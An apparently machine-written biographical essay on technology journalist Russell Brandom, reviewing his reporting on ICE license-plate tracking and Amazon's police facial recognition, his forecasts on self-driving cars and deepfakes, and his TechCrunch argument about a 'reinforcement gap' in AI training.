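# Russell Brandom: Technology Journalist at The Verge, Rest of World and TechCrunch

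## Who is Russell Brandom, and what did he report at The Verge?

Russell Brandom is an American technology journalist. He spent about ten years at The Verge, a US technology news site, where his last role was policy editor. He then moved to Rest of World, and in 2025 he became artificial intelligence editor of TechCrunch. Before that, he often wrote about security and surveillance, including how thieves break into people's accounts and how government agencies buy data about where people drive and what their faces look like.

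The public record of Brandom's career is thin. Most of it comes from Talking Biz News, a trade site that logs hirings and departures in business journalism. Its founder outlined Brandom's career in *Policy editor Brandom departs The Verge* (Roush, 2022) and *Rest of World tech editor Brandom departs* (Roush, 2024). Roush gave no years for anything before The Verge, but Brandom left there in December 2022 after ten years, so he joined in about 2012.

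- Before The Verge: a degree from Yale University, an internship at the online media company BuzzFeed, and a job as staff writer at UrbanDaddy, a lifestyle site and newsletter.
- About 2012 to December 2022: The Verge, as senior reporter and, from September 2018, as policy editor.
- 2023 to October 2024: Rest of World, a nonprofit publication about technology outside the West, as US technology editor.
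- 2025 on: TechCrunch, a news site about startups and their investors, as AI editor.

Kyle Wiggers, the previous AI editor, left TechCrunch in June 2025 (Roush, 2025, *AI editor Wiggers leaving TechCrunch*), so Brandom probably started around mid-2025 or later.

A newsroom's policy desk covers law and regulation, including privacy and antitrust law. It also covers platform policy, meaning the rules that large online services set for their users, developers and content, and the laws that govern those services. The policy editor chooses, assigns and edits the stories. For example, CityLab's *Makena Kelly*, a short biography of a policy reporter at The Verge, lists work on hearings about regulating Facebook and on how people behave on Nextdoor, an app for neighbors. Brandom published his reports on license plate tracking and Amazon's facial recognition in the first half of 2018, when he was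 still a senior reporter.

### ICE and the license plate database

On January 26, 2018, Brandom reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants, had gained access to a nationwide database of license plate sightings. The same day, the California television station KION quoted him in *ICE set to track license plates* (2018) and called the article an "exclusive report". Privacy International's *US Immigration and Customs gains vehicle tracking capabilities* credits the article to "Russell Brandon", a misspelling of his name.

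A license plate reader photographs passing plates, turns each picture into text and files it with the time, date and place. The database belonged to Vigilant Solutions of Livermore, California. According to HSToday's *ICE Acquires License Plate Tracking Data Through Sole Source Contract*, each entry holds a color picture of the vehicle, an infrared picture of the plate, the plate number as the software read it, a time stamp and GPS coordinates. Most of the pictures came from a partner, Digital Recognition Network, which had more than 550 affiliates collecting plates around the country and sold location data to lenders and insurers, partly for repossessing cars. Police departments with cameras on their patrol cars supplied others.

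Brandom put the stock at more than 2 billion photographs, with up to 100 million new sightings a month. (In The Week's *ICE can now track license plates all over America* the photographs became 2 billion license plates, which is far more than the country has vehicles.)

An ICE agent who entered a plate in the database could see every place a camera had caught it in the previous five years, along with two photographs of the vehicle, an address, a time and interactive maps. Route Fifty's *ICE taps into license plate recognition tech* (2018) took these details from ICE's own privacy assessment. The agent could also put plates on an alert list and get an email almost as soon as a camera spotted one. Vigilant's software accepted batches of up to 2,500 plates, according to Common Dreams (2018).

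A single sighting reveals little about a driver, but five years of sightings can reveal their home, workplace and church. ICE acknowledged in a March 2015 privacy assessment, quoted by HSToday, that plate data in bulk could reveal attendance at a place of worship or a protest. Vigilant argued that a plate capture contains no personal information, because an officer must use another system, under the limits of a federal privacy law, to find out who owns the car. That is true of the photograph, but the extra step offers little protection against a law enforcement agency, which looks up owners routinely.

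ICE had disclosed the contract eighteen days before Brandom's article, in a January 8 notice on the government's contracting website titled *Access to Commercially Available LPR Database* (2018). The article's opening, as reproduced in Slashdot's *ICE Is About To Start Tracking License Plates Across the US*, placed the contract "earlier this month", but ICE dated the award to December 22, 2017. ICE did not name Vigilant in the notice, and the award went to Vigilant's partner, a Minnesota company called West Publishing. Brandom got Vigilant's name from an ICE representative. Route Fifty and HSToday both credited The Verge with reporting the deal first, which is fair for identifying the database but less so for discovering the contract. ICE had sought this kind of access before. It withdrew one request for bids in 2014 over privacy concerns and dropped another when it could not agree on a price.

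ICE defended the purchase in a long statement. It said it would not build its own database or add to a commercial one, and that it did not track people unconnected to its investigations or enforcement work. It also said that officers checked plate data against other information before acting on it, that managers approved each account, and that only staff who needed the data for their work had access to it.

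In May 2018 the Northern California branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued for the records, and in March 2019 it published them. According to the ACLU's *Records Reveal ICE Using Mass Surveillance Database to Track People*, more than 9,000 ICE agents had access under a $6.1 million contract, which is a broad interpretation of "only those who need". The agents could search over 5 billion location points from private companies and another 1.5 billion from police, so Brandom's figure of 2 billion photographs was, if anything, too low. HSToday had already found a counter on Digital Recognition Network's website showing more than 6 billion sightings. More surprisingly, the ACLU said that over 80 local police agencies in more than a dozen states had agreed to share their plate data with ICE, and that some officers passed on drivers' information informally by email, in breach of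 local law and ICE's own policies.

A second release in June 2019 bears more directly on ICE's assurances. In *Records Reveal ICE Agents Run Thousands of License Plate Queries a Month*, the ACLU lawyers Talla and Cagle (2019) found over 30,000 queries a month in search logs from seven months of 2018, though ICE's redactions hid how many were repeat attempts on the same plate. The reasons agents entered for their searches included "spouse of target", "pattern of life", "finding a bad guy" and "does Shaggy live in the Bronx?" ICE could argue that a target's spouse is connected to an investigation, but then its promise not to track unconnected people protects rather few, since most of the people ICE looks for have relatives, many of whom drive.

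ICE kept its access despite the controversy. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE gains access to nationwide license plate reader database* lists the 2017 change as fully in effect. ICE has since offered its staff demonstrations of an app that scans a plate on the spot and adds it to a database of billions of records, according to 404 Media's *This App Lets ICE Track Vehicles and Owners Across the Country*. Thomson Reuters, the parent company of West Publishing, adds marriage, voter and ownership records to the plate data.

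### Amazon's facial recognition and the police

On May 22, 2018, Brandom (2018) reported in *Amazon is selling police departments a real-time facial recognition system* that police in Orlando, Florida, and the sheriff's office of Washington County, Oregon, were using Rekognition, an Amazon service that can match a face in an image or video against a database of known faces. Amazon had introduced Rekognition in November 2016 as part of its cloud computing business.

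The ACLU, not Brandom, uncovered this story. It had noticed both customers in Amazon's own marketing, spent six months on public records requests, and released the resulting emails that day in ACLU of Northern California's *Emails Show How Amazon is Selling Facial Recognition System to Law Enforcement*, along with an open letter asking Amazon to stop. Many outlets worked from the same documents, including NPR in *Orlando Police testing Amazon’s real-time facial recognition* and Vice in *Amazon Is Selling Cheap, Real-Time Facial Recognition Technology to Cops*. Brandom credited the ACLU in his first sentence and used The Washington Post's figure for what Washington County paid.

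Brandom was most worried about the project in Orlando, which he wrote was "capable of running real-time facial recognition" through a citywide camera network. His evidence was a talk in Seoul by Ranju Das, who directed Rekognition at Amazon. Das said that cameras all over Orlando were streaming video to Amazon, which searched it for faces as it arrived. Brandom added a statement from Amazon 78 minutes after publication. In the lines he quoted, the company defended new technology in general and did not correct Das.

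Some people in the surveillance trade thought the alarm was exaggerated. One commenter who had examined the full file of documents called the real-time element "likely way overblown" in *Amazon is selling police departments a real-time facial recognition system*, a discussion of the article at the video surveillance publication IPVM.

The commenter was right about Washington County. Brandom wrote that the sheriff's department could scan mug shots "against real-time footage", but the documents did not show this. The sheriff's office told NPR that it did not use Rekognition in real time and did not intend to. Its spokesman, Deputy Jeff Talbot, described a typical case to Orlando Weekly, in which a thief at a store's self-checkout pretends to pay and walks out. Deputies take the video from the kiosk's camera, crop one frame to the face and compare it with about 300,000 booking photos from the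 county jail. Talbot said that state law and the office's own policies ruled out live surveillance, and that deputies could not arrest someone on the basis of a match alone. A sheriff's office has reason to play down its own surveillance, but the ACLU read the documents the same way. Its *Amazon Teams Up With Government to Deploy Dangerous New Facial Recognition Technology* describes the Washington County system as a photo database and a mobile app to which deputies submit images.

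The Orlando case is harder to dismiss. The city became a customer in 2017, and Amazon promised it free consulting to build a "proof of concept", a trial to see whether the technology works. The ACLU had only Amazon's word that live searches were already running across the city, and it added "according to Amazon" each time it made the claim. The police department first told NPR that it was not using the technology "in any public spaces at this time". Two days after Brandom's article, the police chief, John Mina, had to revise that statement. Associated Press (2018) reported that three of the cameras in the test were in public places downtown and five were at police headquarters, and that the software was looking for seven officers who had volunteered. Mina also said that Das had misspoken. Amazon added a correction and an apology to the video of the talk. The Verge's *Orlando Police scramble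 to defend Amazon facial recognition pilot* quoted Amazon's statement that Orlando was testing the system internally and was not using it "in production".

Orlando Weekly later reported that one of the headquarters cameras was at a community recreation center. City officials conceded to the paper that the software might scan passers-by while it searched for the officers, but said the city kept no biometric data from these scans. One old type of camera kept dropping its stream, and the city never received the email meant to announce a match. "We don't even know if the product works," Mina said. According to Security Today's *Orlando Police Department Ends Facial Recognition Pilot Program With Amazon* (2019), a second trial began in October 2018 and ended in July 2019 with very little progress, despite visits from Amazon's staff.

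The headline was right that Amazon was selling live facial recognition to the police in May 2018 and that one city had pointed it at a public street. The word "capable" was too strong for Orlando, and Brandom got the claim from an executive promoting his own product. Adding that the city had not confirmed Das's account would have answered most of the objection.

No one disputed the price, which may have been the more lasting news. NPR reported that police departments had been paying tens of thousands of dollars for facial recognition. According to Biometric Update, Washington County paid $400 to load its booking photos and $6 a month after that, and its deputies ran about 20 searches a day. A department would hardly need a budget request to start at that price.

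Brandom's article did not discuss Rekognition's accuracy, which became the next subject of dispute. According to Orlando Weekly, the ACLU used Rekognition in July 2018 to compare portraits of members of Congress with 25,000 mug shots, at the default setting, which reports a match at 80 percent confidence. The software wrongly matched 28 members, a disproportionate number of them people of color. Amazon replied that 80 percent was fine for recognizing hot dogs and chairs but that police should use at least 95 percent, and later raised that to 99 percent.

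### Other subjects

Brandom also wrote for The Verge about self-driving cars, deepfakes (realistic fake video, audio or imagery of a person made with AI) and account security. His most detailed piece on account security, *Anatomy of a Hack* (Brandom, 2015), published on March 4, 2015, reconstructs an attack on Partap Davis of Albuquerque, New Mexico, who lost $3,000 overnight in October 2014. Although Davis chose strong passwords and did not click on suspicious links, the attacker took over two email accounts, his phone, his Twitter account and his two-factor authenticator, which supplies a second code at login, and emptied his bitcoin wallets. In a later short post on his author page at The Verge, Brandom promoted a series on hacking gadgets, including a USB stick that attacks the computer it is plugged into.

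Two Verge stories from the weeks around the Amazon article cover similar subjects, though it is uncertain whether Brandom wrote them. The first, *Facebook and Google hit with $8.8 billion in lawsuits*, appeared on May 25, 2018, the day the European Union began to enforce its General Data Protection Regulation, which requires companies to have clear consent and a justification for collecting personal data. The story reported that the Austrian privacy activist Max Schrems had filed complaints accusing both companies of coercing users into sharing their data. Schrems sought 3.9 billion euros from Facebook and 3.7 billion from Google.

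The other article, published June 5, 2018, covered a Homeland Security plan to recognize drivers' faces at the Mexican border and drew on documents The Verge itself had obtained through a Freedom of Information Act request. Ordinary facial recognition works poorly through windshields because moving reflections cover the face. Researchers from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee tried cameras set to several focal lengths at once, hoping to separate the driver from the glare. They photographed roughly 1,400 vehicles at each of two crossings, in Nogales, Arizona, and Anzalduas, Texas, without notifying the drivers, according to The Verge's *New Homeland Security system will bring facial recognition to land borders*. Customs and Border Protection planned a year-long pilot at Anzalduas starting that August.

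The Intercept (2024) reported that customs officials said in 2019 that the program had ended, then announced limited new tests in 2021. The cameras captured about three-quarters of drivers and passengers, and about 80 percent of those pictures were usable, which left usable pictures of roughly six in ten travelers. In 2024 the department's inspector general wrote that the government was still "unable to identify a viable camera solution".

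## What did he argue about AI before it became his beat?

At The Verge, Brandom wrote two articles about AI that can now be judged against later events. In *Self-driving cars are headed toward an AI roadblock*, published on July 3, 2018, when he was a senior reporter, he doubted that cars would soon learn to drive themselves safely. In 2019, after becoming policy editor, he published *Deepfake propaganda is not a real problem*, which argued the claim in its title. He was right that driverless cars would arrive late, but wrong about how their safety would develop. His view of deepfakes has held up through several elections, though it left out one serious harm.

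### The self-driving roadblock

Waymo, the driverless car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, said it would start a taxi service in Phoenix in 2018, and General Motors planned one for 2019 using a car with no steering wheel or pedals (Los Angeles Times, 2018). But Brandom wrote that AI experts increasingly feared self-driving systems might need "years, if not decades" before they could reliably avoid accidents, a warning quoted in *Apple wraps itself in AI just in time for another 'AI winter'* (Peters, 2018).

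His reasons concerned deep learning, in which layered neural networks learn patterns from large amounts of data. A network trained on thousands of labeled pictures of bicycles will usually recognize another bicycle that looks like them. It has more trouble with things that only loosely resemble its training data. Engineers call the ability to handle such things generalization. Mind Matters' *Self-driving cars hit an unnoticed pothole* (2018), which quotes the article at length, gives its own examples of what a car might meet on a residential street, including parade floats and "guys pushing a fridge on casters".

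Brandom cited new work suggesting that deep learning was worse at generalization than researchers had thought, though they had long hoped that better algorithms would improve it. In one study, a network labeled the same polar bear a baboon, a mongoose or a weasel in successive frames of a video, depending on small shifts in the background.

He then described three crashes, each with what he called an "unusual wrinkle". In 2016 a Tesla Model S drove at full speed into a white trailer that rode high off the ground and reflected the sun. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road, after its software classified her as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle. In California, a Tesla Model X steered toward a barrier and sped up, for reasons nobody had explained.

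Brandom concluded from these cases that accidents might not become rarer as the cars drove more miles. Optimists assumed that the data from more driving would reduce crashes. But Brandom reasoned that if nearly every crash involves something unforeseen, and the software cannot apply what it learned from one unforeseen event to the next, each new one is as dangerous as the last.

Brandom drew that conclusion himself. The talk of an "AI winter", a slump in funding and interest after inflated expectations, came from experts such as Gary Marcus, a New York University psychologist who was bracing for one. Marcus shares the underlying worry. In a later essay, *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes*, he wrote that the trouble with driverless cars was still "edge cases", unusual circumstances that confound machine learning.

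The three crashes were weak evidence for such a broad claim. Two involved Teslas, whose Autopilot, as Brandom noted, relied on the driver to step in when something unexpected happened. The Uber crash fits his argument better, but only in part. According to the Los Angeles Times, federal investigators said in a preliminary report that the car's sensors had detected the woman but its decision-making software had discounted the data as a probable false alarm. That is a different fault from being unable to tell what an obstacle is.

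*The Limits of Autonomy*, a student essay on the Harvard Digital Data Design Institute's website, drew a more modest conclusion from the article, that if some accidents are inherently unpredictable, driverless cars may prevent fewer deaths than Waymo would like people to believe. This claim is easier to defend because it allows for substantial progress.

### Andrew Ng, Rodney Brooks and the pogo stick

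Brandom also interviewed Andrew Ng, a prominent machine learning researcher who supported the startup Drive.AI. (Brandom called him its founder, but the Los Angeles Times reported that Ng's wife had co-founded it and that Ng ran a fund that invested in it.) Brandom asked whether a modern system could handle a pedestrian on a pogo stick if it had never seen one. Ng thought many teams could manage this at a crosswalk, and added that bouncing on a pogo stick in the middle of a highway would be dangerous anyway. He suggested that companies should "partner with the government to ask people to be lawful and considerate". Brandom summed this up as training bystanders to anticipate the cars, or making roads safe for the cars "instead of the other way around".

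Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and professor emeritus at MIT, responded on his blog in *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*. He agreed with the article's general pessimism and with the technical problems its interviewees had described, but the passage on Ng appalled him. He wrote that he hoped Ng had not said these things and attributed them to a "Professor Confused".

Brooks objected that the industry had promised cars that would fit into existing roads and eliminate traffic deaths, but Ng's proposal required everyone else to change first. Brooks argued that if governments could change everyone's behavior, they should do it at once and save the 35,000 people who die on American roads each year, without driverless cars. He pointed out that airports use glass walls to keep people away from driverless trains, and predicted that society would sooner confine driverless cars to set areas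 than accept poor safety from them.

Some of Brooks's anger was at Brandom's wording, since Ng's quoted remarks do not mention training anyone. But Ng soon confirmed that the summary was fair. In August 2018 he told the Los Angeles Times that people had learned to keep off railroad tracks and to drive carefully around school buses, and that self-driving cars were no different. Marcus replied that Ng was "just redefining the goal posts", and that if safety required separating the cars from everyone else, the technology already existed in the form of trains. There was a precedent for Ng's view. Peter Norton, a historian at the University of Virginia, told the newspaper that jaywalking became a crime in most of the United States because carmakers lobbied for it in the 1920s. Uber and Waymo said they were building cars for the world as it is.

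### How the forecast turned out

The delay in self-driving cars came as Brandom expected, and so did a winter of sorts. In October 2022, Oreskovic (2022) wrote in *A long cold winter is here for self driving cars* that believers in the technology would eventually be proved right but might wait quite a while. AI as a whole had no such winter, and OpenAI released ChatGPT the next month.

Driverless taxis are now an ordinary service in parts of the United States. Waymo's service reached 14 cities in September 2026, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). In October the company opened rides to anyone with its app in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, as it announced in *From the road* (2026). It gave about 1.5 million rides in California in September, 50% more than a year earlier, according to Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record,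 But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026).

This growth allows a test of Brandom's claim about mileage, and the claim fails. Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that the number of crashes involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled as the fleet expanded, but the rate per mile fell and most crashes were minor. Across California, collisions dropped from 291 in the second quarter of 2026 to 201 in the third, although the cars drove 18 percent more miles. Hubbard puts the third-quarter rate at 6.0 per million miles, counting any contact, however slight, which is the lowest in seven quarters of data. Nearly half of those miles were driven without a passenger, which could make the rate per mile look better, but collisions per ride also fell by about 29 percent.

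Waymo's cars also compare well with human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, compared about 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion human-driven miles from the same places and period. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile and 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction ranged from 76 percent in Phoenix to 35 percent in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4 percent higher than for human drivers. Waymo's cars were also unlikely to be the striking vehicle or the main contributor to a crash, according to the study's abstract, *Rise of the machines*.

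Waymo's own figures cover more driving and are even more favorable. The company reports 271 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026, with 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. It puts the difference at 55 crashes, which implies about three for Waymo's cars and about 58 for human drivers.

These comparisons have limits. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that during the IIHS study period, Waymo's driverless cars stayed off freeways, where 22 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen, and often drove empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Quartz (2026) added that the cars in Waymo's data kept to urban roads the company had mapped in advance. A little over one person dies per 100 million miles driven in the US, so even 271 million miles is too short a distance for a firm comparison of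 deaths. The data also cover only Waymo, so they are little help in judging Tesla, which is also testing driverless cars.

Even allowing for these limits, the gap is too wide for the 2018 argument to hold up. Brandom seems to have made two mistakes. He treated most crashes as the result of strange events, but many happen because people drink, speed or look at their phones while driving. A computer can avoid all of those without learning to recognize unusual objects such as pogo sticks. He also assumed that a car must identify an object to avoid it. Driverless cars carry radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with lasers, so they can detect something solid ahead and brake without knowing what it is.

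His point about generalization has held up better. Waymo employs people who help its cars remotely when they stop, and they did so 161,824 times in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about once every 200 miles. Hubbard found the same rate per mile in the previous quarter, so the cars were colliding less without needing less help. Not every stop involves something unusual, and two quarters is a short period. But a car that waits for a person to sort out a confusing scene avoids a crash without learning to generalize. Waymo has also confined its service to chosen areas, much as Brooks predicted. Nobody yet sells a car that drives itself on any road in any conditions with no human present, and "years, if not decades" remains a reasonable forecast for that.

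### Deepfakes and propaganda

Brandom's 2019 article challenged politicians' and journalists' fear that deepfake videos would swing elections. Deepfake software typically learns from recordings of someone's face or voice and generates new ones in which the person appears to do or say whatever the maker likes. In a passage that Mind Matters (2019) quoted, Brandom described a year of "wringing our hands about a crisis that doesn't exist".

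He based his argument on what propagandists had done. While tools for faking video were available, he wrote, misinformation campaigns had targeted the French elections, the Mueller investigation into Russian interference and the Democratic primaries. False stories and rumors had fed sectarian riots in Sri Lanka and Myanmar, and trolls from Russia, Iran and Saudi Arabia had swarmed Twitter to silence their opponents. These people had every motive to deceive and few scruples about it, yet they got by with plain lies, because a made-up story is easy to write and readers who want to believe it don't need video.

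One of his examples is weak. He may have meant the French presidential election, but that took place in spring 2017, and the face-swapping software that gave deepfakes their name did not spread online until late that year. The other cases support him well enough, as does the best-known political fake of 2019, a video of Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, that used slowed-down real footage to make her seem drunk.

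The argument covers only propaganda. People also use deepfake software to make sexual images of others without their consent, which harms the victim whether or not any viewer is fooled. Election campaigns rarely used deepfakes, but that is not evidence about this harm, and a reader who applied the headline to deepfakes in general would be misled.

Events at first supported Brandom's view on elections. In 2019 politicians warned that viral deepfakes would pollute the 2020 US vote, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told Congress that the technology was an "emerging threat". Vice later judged that the warnings had proved "without merit" in 2020.

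By the next round of elections, the tools were cheap. Before Bangladesh voted in January 2024, a pro-government news site posted a video in which an invented news anchor accused American diplomats of interfering. The software that reportedly produced it cost as little as $24 a month. Ingram writes in *AI-generated deepfakes are not the problem* that it is unclear whether this or any other misinformation affected the result, an overwhelming win for the governing party. A study of 78 election deepfakes also supports Brandom. It found that cheap fakes, manipulated media that need no AI, were far more common than deepfakes and just as effective.

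The philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote argues that the predicted deepfake catastrophe did not happen because people rarely rely on their eyes alone and also ask where evidence came from, according to *How dangerous are deepfakes?* (2023), a blog post that quotes a summary of his work. Predictions of disaster assume that people believe whatever looks real enough. Viewers have long practice with altered pictures. In 1904 the critic Sadakichi Hartmann observed that nearly every professional photographer altered pictures, and unretouched photography became an ideal only later in the twentieth century. On this view, a convincing video from an unknown account should persuade few people who would not have believed the same claim in writing.

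The most serious objection to Brandom is that once everyone knows deepfakes exist, a politician caught on a genuine recording can call it fake. This objection holds even if he was right about nearly all of this. Researchers call the politician's advantage the "liar's dividend", and the Columbia Journalism Review described it as perhaps the greatest risk, ahead of convincing deepfakes themselves. Brandom could not have detected it by counting the fakes that propagandists made, because a liar can dismiss real footage without making a fake.

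On Habgood-Coote's account, a recording from a trusted newspaper can survive a politician's denial, but a bystander's phone video of soldiers shooting protesters has no such backing, and that is where people need protection most. Vice reported that talk of deepfakes was giving authoritarian governments an excuse to dismiss real evidence of atrocities, and that people online had questioned a genuine exercise video that happened to capture the 2021 coup in Myanmar. Sam Gregory, who works on video evidence for the human rights group Witness, blamed the rhetoric that "seeing is no longer believing" for helping authoritarians and conspiracy theorists. This partly supports Brandom, who had complained about the same rhetoric. But it also means that the alarm about deepfakes itself did damage, and that deepfakes can cause a real propaganda problem even when nobody uses them.

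*Deepfakes and democracy*, a philosophy paper published in 2025, describes a more pessimistic version, which it calls nihilistic. On this view, the real threat is that the existence of deepfakes counts against reforming politics to be more truth-oriented. Reformers usually want voters to rely more on evidence, which is harder to recommend if recordings are no longer good evidence. Election results can't confirm or refute this claim, because it is about how deepfakes affect the case for reform.

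Better tools are the other reason to doubt that the 2019 conclusion will last. In *Remember that 'drunk Pelosi' video?*, Kennedy quotes Isabelle Frances-Wright of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, who says propagandists once had to choose between the quality of human troll farms and the scale of bots but can now have both. Kennedy contrasts a crude Russian meme from 2016, in which a satanic Hillary Clinton boxed with Jesus, with a later video tied to Russia in which Kamala Harris seemed to say that Donald Trump had refused to "die with dignity".

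This weakens Brandom's argument from convenience. Propagandists may have preferred plain lies in 2019 because a good deepfake took skill and time, but now it takes little of either. AI can also help them without deepfakes. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) uses a definition of computational propaganda that covers political messages produced and amplified by automated means, which includes ordinary text posted in bulk. So AI could become important to propaganda even if Brandom's narrower claim about fake video remains true. The evidence for that claim comes mostly from elections up to 2024, but the tools have improved a lot since.

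In both articles Brandom distrusted a popular forecast and checked it against how people were using the technology at the time. This worked better for deepfakes, because he could examine several large campaigns whose operators had already shown what they preferred. For cars he had only three crashes from an industry that had barely started, and he mistook the limits of its 2018 software for limits on what its engineers could do.

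## How did AI become his main subject?

AI became Brandom's full-time subject in mid-2025, when he joined TechCrunch as its AI editor. At Rest of World, from 2023 to 2024, he had covered American technology companies abroad, and AI was one topic among several. A few months into the TechCrunch job, he published his most general argument about AI, on why some of its skills improve much faster than others.

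### Rest of World and Exporter

Rest of World advertised for a US tech editor in the summer of 2022, and the advertisement, which Talking Biz News carried, did not mention AI. The editor would oversee coverage of how "companies like Google, Meta, and Apple collide with regional cultures" outside the West, and of how leading companies and investors thought about those regions when they built or marketed products. The editor would also be the publication's "ambassador to Silicon Valley" and find sources among executives, employees and investors. Applications closed on August 31, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

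Brandom got the job after he left The Verge. Talking Biz News said he would cover companies such as Apple, Amazon and Meta.

Rest of World had launched in May 2020. Its name is a joke about the label multinationals use in financial reports for all the markets they don't list separately. Anup Kaphle, its editor in chief, described the newsroom in the Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023). Only five of the 22 full-time editorial staff worked in the United States, including the US tech editor in New York. Regional editors in Mexico, Nigeria, Japan, India and Hong Kong assigned stories to local reporters and freelancers. They could start with how people in a country used technology, while Brandom started with the companies that sold it.

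Most of the money came from Sophie Schmidt, who had committed at least $60 million. Her father, Eric Schmidt, once ran Google, one of the companies the US tech editor was supposed to cover. Kaphle told the Columbia Journalism Review that Sophie Schmidt had no oversight of which stories the site commissioned and had never vetoed one. Kaphle worked for Schmidt, so her assurance is limited evidence, but the site did publish unwelcome stories about Google. In May 2024 it reported on Chileans trying to stop Google, Amazon and Microsoft from doubling the number of data centers in their country.

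*Rest of World's Brandom to write new tech newsletter* (Ahmed, 2023) announced on May 12, 2023 that Brandom would write a weekly newsletter called Exporter, starting in June, about the global impact of American technology companies. Brandom interpreted the subject broadly. *Access & Connectivity*, a list of Rest of World articles, includes two issues under his name, one from November 2, 2023 about the internet blackout in Gaza and one from June 27, 2024 about OpenAI and China. The second is the clearest example of AI coverage that he wrote himself at Rest of World.

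In that issue, *OpenAI Cuts Its Last and Most Important Link to China* (Brandom, 2024) reported that developers in China, who were still using OpenAI's API, would lose access in a week and a half, on July 9. An API lets one company's software send requests to another's, so a Chinese developer could build an app that passed its users' questions to an OpenAI model and displayed the answers. ChatGPT had been unavailable in China more or less from the beginning, but Brandom argued that the API mattered more because it powered apps that filled out forms, flagged problems in internal data and automated other work at scale.

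That distinction is useful because someone who knew only that ChatGPT was unavailable in China might have assumed the country had already lost access to OpenAI's models. The subtitle, "A milestone in the militarization of AI", is harder to assess. The uses Brandom listed were ordinary office tasks, but a country's access to AI can matter to its rivals even if most customers use it for office work.

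Rest of World published other work on AI while Brandom was there, but there is no evidence that he wrote or edited it. The site tested ChatGPT in Bengali, Kurdish and Tamil, for example, and in April 2024 it launched a tracker of how people were using AI in that year's elections. GIJN's *How Rest of World Tracks AI Use in 2024 Elections* (2024) describes the tracker through an interview with Victoria Turk, the site's features director. Contributors in each country looked for examples and used detection software, outside researchers and local fact-checkers to check whether AI had really produced them. They also recorded harmless uses. Imran Khan's party in Pakistan used AI to give a video speech on his behalf while he was in prison, and the opposition in Belarus created a ChatGPT-powered candidate that could answer questions too dangerous for a real one. Like Brandom's 2019 article on deepfakes,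 the tracker covered what campaigns had done, but GIJN does not mention him.

Outside the newsroom, Brandom served as an external evaluator for the 2024–2026 Just Tech Fellowship, a program of the Social Science Research Council.

### AI editor at TechCrunch

Talking Biz News reported that TechCrunch had hired Brandom as AI editor and gave Rest of World as his most recent employer. He probably started in June or July 2025, since the previous AI editor left in June and he was writing for TechCrunch by July. There is no public account of what he did between leaving Rest of World in October 2024 and joining TechCrunch.

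His articles at TechCrunch have covered products, companies and the people who run them. In July 2025 he wrote about AI coding tools that run in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. In February 2026 he covered departures from the founding team of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and in March he covered OpenAI's GPT-5.4 model. He also appears on Equity, TechCrunch's startup podcast, where he interviewed OpenAI's head of startups in November 2025 and in June 2026 joined an episode about SpaceX's stock market listing. That episode is his latest dated work found at TechCrunch, so he may well still be its AI editor, but this is unconfirmed.

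Brandom has no known public position on AI safety, alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend), the risk of human extinction or how governments should regulate AI. The subtitle about militarization comes closest to one, but it is a single phrase about a company's decision, and editors often write subtitles. An AI editor has to cover many subjects because they are news, so his choice of stories is weak evidence of his opinions.

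### The reinforcement gap

In October 2025, Brandom published *The Reinforcement Gap* in TechCrunch. He argued that AI was improving quickly at skills a computer can test, such as writing code, but slowly at skills it can't test, such as writing a good email. He attributed the difference to reinforcement learning, a training method that scores a model's attempts and makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

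Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, explains in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* how reinforcement learning differs from the training that comes before it. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of mostly human writing, which pushes it toward imitating people. In reinforcement learning, the model gets a problem and generates a chain of reasoning that may or may not solve it. Training then makes successful kinds of reasoning more likely and unsuccessful kinds less likely.

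Suppose a developer wants a short program that puts a list of names in alphabetical order, and has ten tests that a correct program should pass. The model makes eight attempts. Three pass every test and score 1, while the other five score 0, so the average score is 0.375. In one common form of the method, the developer subtracts the average from each score, which gives +0.625 for each success and −0.375 for each failure. The training software then adjusts the model in proportion to these numbers, so that it becomes more likely to write programs like the three good ones. (If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every number is zero and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need problems that the model can solve only some of the time.)

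Nobody has to read the programs. The developer can repeat the process with millions of problems, and the main limit is computing power, which AI companies can buy.

Now suppose the task is to write an email asking a landlord to fix the heating. A computer can check that the email mentions the heating and is under 100 words, but these checks hardly distinguish a tactful email from a rude one. The developer could pay people to grade the drafts, but as Toner points out, the model then gets only as many attempts as the developer can pay people to grade, and grading takes time. Harder tasks also need more specialized graders, so a company training a model to write legal briefs may have to hire lawyers.

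Sending the drafts to real landlords would work badly too. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI and Tesla, wrote in November 2025 that for an AI to practice a task, it must be able to start again from scratch, make many attempts efficiently and have the results rewarded (quoted in Willison, 2025). A landlord who has already received one email about the heating will read the second one differently, and no landlord will read the million emails that practice might require.

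Automatic tests also help after training. If a computer can recognize a correct answer, a user can let the model try a problem many times and keep the attempt that works. For a task like writing an email, the user has to read the attempts to choose one. Toner gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which scored 88 percent on ARC-AGI, a difficult reasoning benchmark, after making 1,024 attempts at each problem. OpenAI did not disclose how it chose which answer to submit.

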